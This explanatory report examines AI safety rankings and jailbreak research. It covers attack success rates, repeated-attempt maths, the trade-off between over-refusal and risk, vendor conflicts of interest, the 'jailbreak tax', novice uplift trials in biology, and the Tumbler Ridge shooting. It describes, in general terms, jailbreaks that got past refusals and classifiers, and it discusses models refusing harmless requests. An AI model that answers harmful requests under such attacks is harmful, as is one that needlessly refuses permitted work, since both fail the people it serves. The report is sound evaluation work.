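A single setting can affect a model's resistance to attacks as much as the choice of company does. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast reduced its attack success rate in conversation by 45 points, so a ranking that lists only "Grok 4.1 Fast" would be badly wrong for the model either with reasoning or without it. Cisco tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, so the rates don't describe what customers would encounter.

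Scale's 1,849 prompts were all single messages, so the two models that scored best might do considerably worse in a longer attack. Scale's own advice, from Oathout and colleagues, is to score a conversation as a whole, because three partial answers may add up to a working tool. They also recommend testing models as coding agents, since that is how attackers use them.

A ranking that judges only final answers would also give DeepSeek-R1 the same credit for a refusal as a model whose reasoning trace is hidden, even if R1's visible trace had already shown the user the harmful details.

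### Prompts that never adapt

Reusing recorded attacks as a fixed prompt set can change what a benchmark tests. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, a page in a Stanford catalogue of benchmark data, describes how the HELM Safety leaderboard, also from Stanford, uses transcripts of people attacking an Anthropic model. Those people could respond to what the model wrote, but the leaderboard tests new models with a static set of 995 prompts taken from the transcripts.

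Two results from the same benchmark can also come from different procedures. According to AIMS's *HarmBench*, the original version of that benchmark applies 16 attack methods to its requests and uses its own classifier to judge responses. HELM Safety sends the requests directly and uses a different judge. A low harmful-response rate on HELM Safety's version means a model refuses plain requests, which most leading models now do. The catalogue marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well.

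*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) was an attempt to make results comparable. It cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Companies could choose which results to report. The rankings of late 2026 solve part of this problem because an outside group runs the same test on dozens of models, whether or not they score well.

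Fixed tests may also partly measure general ability. Cisco cites research by Ren and colleagues which found that resistance to static attacks rises closely with a model's capabilities, while resistance to adaptive attacks rises much less. A newer model can therefore climb a static ranking even if its developer made no particular effort on safety. The improvement still makes the model safer against people who use old tricks, but the ranking is a weak guide to how it would fare against someone inventing a new one.

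Gray Swan's contestants invent attacks against live models, and the company draws on those attacks for its benchmarks. The attacks are more recent than those in a public collection from 2023, and the private questions are harder to train on. But a new model may still have an advantage over the models on which contestants found the jailbreaks.

### What happens after 50 attempts

A rate of 1.4% per attempt sounds reassuring, but attackers can try again. If every attempt is independent and has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one break in *n* attempts is

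1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

This gives the following results for Gray Swan's chemical weapons rates:

| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra (1.4% each) | Gemini 4 Neon (5.7% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |
| 200 | 94% | Almost 100% |

Gemini 4 Neon is about four times as likely as Astra to be broken in one attempt, but less than twice as likely in 50 and hardly more likely in 200. The ranking matters more for someone who gives up after a few attempts than for someone who keeps trying. The gap may be better expressed as the number of attempts needed for an even chance of breaking each model, which is about 49 for Astra and 12 for Neon.

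Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the danger when the same people or prompts keep failing. If half of all attackers have a 2.8% chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 1.4%, but only 38% of attackers will have succeeded after 50 attempts. A service that bans an account after a few suspicious messages would reduce the figure further.

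Attackers had uneven success in Gray Swan's November contest. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model. If every message had the same independent chance, someone who sent only 11 would have had about a one in four chance of a break. The average participant sent more than 1,200, yet only 1,179 people (26%) ever broke a model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Some people probably sent a handful of messages while others sent many thousands, and skill must have varied a great deal as well.

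The formula understates the danger when attackers learn. If an attacker learned enough from each failure to raise the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, starting from 1.4%, the chance of a break within 50 attempts would be 86% instead of 51%. Attackers can also share what they find, so once someone posts a working jailbreak, the next person may need only one attempt.

Results also depend on what a test counts as an attempt. The contest counts every message. Cisco's conversations each contained about five attacks, but a tester could count the whole conversation as one attempt. Fifty attempts might therefore mean a few minutes of typing or several days of work, and a company could make its model look safer by counting in smaller units.

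FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put a price on universal jailbreaks, which are worth much more to an attacker than a single lucky success.

### How counting over-refusal changes a ranking

A ranking based only on harmful answers doesn't measure over-refusal, so some tests add harmless requests. AIMS's *XSTest* describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless but dangerous-sounding questions with unsafe ones.

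Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on weapons, terrorism and crime, does the same for 500 expert-written attack prompts. For each prompt, the testers wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response contains something usable. Three language models vote on the answers, and the share of "yes" verdicts gives a risk score from 0 to 100. A separate score gives the percentage of harmless counterpart prompts that the tested model refuses. To avoid favouring one company, the prompt writers developed their attacks against a range of leading models, whereas Malicious-Educator used only o1.

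The published results from September 2025 describe old models, but they show the effect clearly. As an illustration, the last two columns below show the average of the two scores after each is subtracted from 100, first with risk counting double and then with equal weight.

| Model | Risk | Harmless requests refused | Average, risk double | Average, equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% | 84.3 | 83.0 |
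| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% | 86.9 | 88.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning on | 18.1 | 5.2% | 86.2 | 88.4 |
| o1 | 19.4 | 5.1% | 85.4 | 87.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% | 50.2 | 62.6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of the 26 models in Scale's table, although Scale treats it as tied with o3. But it refused about one harmless request in five, so it drops to fourth place if risk counts twice as much as refusals of harmless requests, and to ninth if the two count equally. It would stay ahead of o3 only if risk made up at least 82% of the combined score. R1's position at the bottom hardly depends on the weights, because its risk score of 74 outweighs the benefit of almost never refusing a harmless request.

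The Safety Index involves the same choice, and it gives refusals more weight. That is reasonable for the harms it covers, because helping with a chemical weapon is far worse than refusing a chemistry student. But the correct weight depends on who is using the ranking. A school might prefer a model that refuses too often, while a security company would be unable to use it for much of its work. Oathout and colleagues point out that most people who ask for help with security tools are defenders. Publishing both rates next to the combined score lets readers choose their own weights.

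Testers write the harmless prompts to resemble harmful requests, so a 5% refusal rate on them doesn't mean that a model would refuse one in 20 requests from an ordinary user. The rate is a way to compare models on hard cases.

### Who publishes the rankings

Most of these rankings come from companies with something to sell. In its post, Scale describes the red-teaming it does for AI developers, businesses and government bodies, and argues that models need this kind of testing. Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits if customers believe a model's built-in safeguards aren't enough. In the title of its report, Cisco says that closed models "collapse" under repeated pressure. That word is fair for Gemini 3 Pro, at 73%, but less so for Claude Opus 4.5, at 11%.

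The publishers also work with each other and with companies whose models they rank. Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of AI risks for businesses that it developed with Nvidia and Microsoft. The list's supporters include Gray Swan, Scale, Cisco and several model developers. Nvidia and Microsoft had already published a joint paper on the risks of open-weight models, which Scovetta (2026) introduced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, an October post on Microsoft's security blog.

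On the day the index came out, Nvidia also launched a set of tools called Model Risk Bench, according to IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026). Companies can use it to compare models, retrain one to fix its weaknesses, retest it and then run it with Nvidia's software. Cisco contributed some of the tools. Nvidia therefore helps define the risks, develops models that others rank and offers a way to improve a poor result.

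None of this shows that anyone changed a score, and some evidence suggests they didn't. Gray Swan supports the same list of risks as Nvidia, yet it named an Nvidia model the easiest to break in its November contest. It also publishes an independence policy. However, its tracker lists a version of the Nvidia model as "Gray Swan Cygnet", which suggests that the company now ranks a model it helped to protect. That entry therefore warrants more caution than the rest.

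Commercial ties probably influence what the companies choose to measure more than they influence individual scores. A vendor of filters has good reason to test models without filters, and a company that sells expert red-teaming has good reason to emphasise attacks that only experts can carry out, though both kinds of test are useful. The Safety Index also includes a version of Scale's Fortress benchmark, so a model's results on the two are not fully independent.

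## Whether a harmful answer gives real help

Most safeguard tests count harmful answers without checking whether those answers would work. FAR.AI's judge, for example, looked for specific and relevant detail but not for accuracy. How much a failed refusal helps an offender depends on four questions:

- Is the answer correct?
- Is it complete enough to act on?
- Does it add anything to what a search engine would find?
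- Can the person carry it out?

In the CCDH and CNN study, ChatGPT gave out campus maps that took no skill to use, but a search engine would probably have found them too. Instructions for growing a virus might be correct, complete and hard to find, yet useless to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Zhou and colleagues found that unsafe answers from reasoning models were more detailed than those from other models, but a detailed answer can still be wrong.

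### What a jailbreak costs in accuracy

A jailbreak can get a model to answer but also make the answer worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures this loss in quality. Few people have the expertise to grade bomb-making instructions, so the researchers used questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics or biology, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals, and graded the answers.

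Some of the models refused because of an instruction in the system prompt, and others because the team had trained them to. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team reworded ordinary arithmetic so that it sounded criminal, which triggered the model's own refusal training. The tax is the share of normal accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

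Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't raise the tax.

Jailbroken models lost up to 92% of their accuracy, with the largest loss on mathematics. In one experiment, a jailbreak reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on primary-school problems by 91%. The model normally solved 93.9% of them, so it must have solved only about 8% when jailbroken. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and an attack's success rate didn't predict how much accuracy the model lost. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy, even though some of the attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time. Larger Llama models lost about as much as smaller ones.

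A year later, Anthropic found much smaller losses in its strongest model. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless multiple-choice science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from bug bounty participants and government red-teamers. On average, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting, and even when jailbroken it outscored an unattacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every set.

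The two studies differ on whether more capable models lose less performance when jailbroken, but they used different attacks. Nineteen of Anthropic's 28 jailbreaks disguise the text, so a weak model may fail because it can't decode the question. The largest losses in the ETH Zurich study came from attacks in which a second model rewrites the prompt, and Anthropic's set has none of these. If the rewriting changes the question, even a more capable model will probably answer the wrong question.

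Jailbreaks by the most skilled attackers may barely reduce a model's ability. One automated attack lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2% and got at least 92% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers on each of three models. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to assume that jailbreaks will weaken a model when arguing that it is safe to release. FAR.AI's finding that a jailbroken DeepSeek V4-Pro kept almost all of its ability supports that advice.

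Still, the loss does not seem to have disappeared. Across the five Claude models, it was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%.

Small losses may matter more in a long plan because errors add up. In an invented example, a plan has ten steps, the model normally gets each one right 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the plan. The chance of a fully correct plan is

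0.95^10 ≈ 60%

If a jailbreak lowers accuracy on each step by 7.7%, to about 87.7%, the chance falls to

0.877^10 ≈ 27%

Someone who can spot and fix a bad step would lose much less, so the tax probably protects better against novices than against experts.

### Correct steps and complete plans

Even without a jailbreak, the best models often fail to combine correct steps into a working plan. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested this in molecular cloning, a routine laboratory technique for joining and copying pieces of DNA. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, passed 27% of the tasks that asked for a full protocol, and it seldom failed for lack of basic knowledge.

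Repeated attempts helped GPT-6 Astra, which solved 36 of the 50 protocol tasks at least once in ten attempts. With a 27% pass rate per attempt, it would have solved about 48 if all the tasks had been equally hard, so some were probably much too hard for it. Extra attempts help only if the user can tell the good protocol from the bad ones, which an expert might manage but a novice usually couldn't.

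*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found a similar weakness in changes to existing protocols. Models did fairly well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but worse when the task called for an expert's sense of which approach was most likely to work.

These weaknesses may not last. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer reveal much about new models. The models' recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risks.

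### Compared with a search engine

To measure how much a model helps people beyond what they can find online, researchers need a control group that has internet access but no model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) made this comparison for biology problems that people can solve at a computer. One group could use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants spent up to 13 hours on a task.

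The group with models did significantly better on nearly all the tasks. According to Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, novices with models beat trained experts on several benchmarks. The commentary *Novice Uplift?* objects that the headline figure, a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy, overstates the benefit, because accuracy rose from about 5% to only 17%. But models clearly helped these novices more than a search engine did, and the study suggests that participants could have used them better.

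### A trial in a real laboratory

The fourth question, whether a person can carry out the instructions, is the hardest to test because someone has to do the work by hand. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether such a model would let a beginner do anything new in a laboratory.

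Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, four in five of them undergraduates. The research group Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum was one of the funders.

The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups. One could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models, then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

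Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, molecular cloning, producing virus particles and measuring genetic material. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

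The main measure was success in all three central tasks: growing cells, cloning and producing virus.

| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, those who met the attendance requirement | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main result could easily be due to chance. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have been ahead. The model group's advantage in growing cells was statistically significant only among participants who met the attendance requirement. But the model group succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

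Hong and colleagues estimated that access to AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. They combined the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the AI models might have reduced the chance of success somewhat or more than doubled it. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site takes the results as some evidence against a large effect.

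The trial had little power to detect a moderate effect because so few people in either group completed the central tasks. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to do so. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that the model made no difference.

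Experts and experienced forecasters had also expected more, predicting success rates of 12% and 27%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

Participants' experience suggests why the models helped so little. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models came to see them as less useful, while those without access grew more convinced that models would have helped. Participants who used the models more didn't succeed more often at growing cells.

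The trial also left out much of what a real offender would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, set up a workspace, avoid notice or combine the tasks into one project. The absolute success rates are therefore a poor guide to how many novices could manage the whole process outside the trial. How including those steps would affect uplift is less clear, because a model might help with some of them.

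### How much the models' mistakes mattered

The effect may be small because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing something and can't easily write down. If so, better models might not increase the effect much. Another possible explanation is that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice, in which case newer models could give better advice and have a larger effect.

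Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found evidence for the second explanation. With others at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on the cloning task, which begins with deciding which materials to combine and by what method, a decision that needs no manual skill.

The original analysis may have overstated how much a lack of practical skill held people back. It counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempts, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 12 out of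 29, or 41%.

The models had often given wrong advice at this point. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the cloning task, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work.

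A reanalysis can't replace a new trial, and there seems to be no published laboratory trial of similar size with models from 2026. The best evidence on what a novice can do with a model's help is therefore more than a year old. Treating the 2025 result as reassurance about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5 would be a mistake.

### When the model can do the work itself

In hacking, the user's own skill matters less because the model can carry out an attack with software tools. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two of OpenAI's Astra models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, defeated the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. In response, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that such progress "changes the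 risk calculus for all organisations".

The result shows what the models can do without a person's help, not how much they add to what a person can already do (uplift). A professional hacker may already have most of these abilities, and a beginner might gain a great deal but never get past the safeguards on the public versions.

There is very little evidence about beginners. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used AI agents to try to reach the standard of a national competition. With one student and no control group, the study can't measure how much the agents helped. A randomised trial would be easier to run in hacking than in biology because it needs computers instead of a laboratory, but there doesn't seem to be a published one with current models.

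### What is known about real offenders

Public accounts of misuse often show that an offender used a chatbot, but not what they gained from it. For example, there are signs that Boko Haram members used six chatbots, but these don't prove that the answers were correct or that the group couldn't have found the same information elsewhere.

The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, is better documented, especially what OpenAI's account monitoring detected. In June 2025, the company's abuse detection identified the future attacker's ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, writes that automated systems had flagged conversations describing gun violence scenarios. OpenAI considered telling the police but decided that the activity didn't meet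 its threshold for doing so, and banned the account.

On 10 February 2026, eight months later, the 18-year-old killed eight people, six at a school, and then herself. She had got past the systems meant to stop banned users from returning, and OpenAI discovered her second account only after the police named her, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring had found her first account, but the ban did not alert anyone who could have intervened.

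Later that month, OpenAI announced further steps and said that, under rule changes it had already made, it would have sent the content to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). A lower threshold for reporting could also send the police messages from people with no plan to hurt anyone, because many people who write about violence are novelists, worried parents or angry teenagers. DW reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police.

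British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September. The province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The lawsuit bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Both this claim and OpenAI's account could be true, since the leaders may have overruled the staff because they thought the case fell below the threshold. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported that 30 more plaintiffs, including survivors, brought the total to 37 claims in separate legal action.

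ChatGPT's contribution to the Tumbler Ridge shooting is still in dispute. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) reports an allegation that the shooter got tactical advice from ChatGPT. A 90-page complaint describes conversations before the shooting and alleges that ChatGPT wrote violent stories for her, according to Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*.

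These allegations describe different kinds of harm. If ChatGPT gave tactical advice, the four questions apply, and a court could ask whether the advice was sound, whether she could have found it elsewhere and whether she used it. A violent story may contain no usable information, but it could still encourage someone already thinking about an attack, and a test for actionable detail alone would miss that. The full chat history would help settle what ChatGPT told her, but British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to share it with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).
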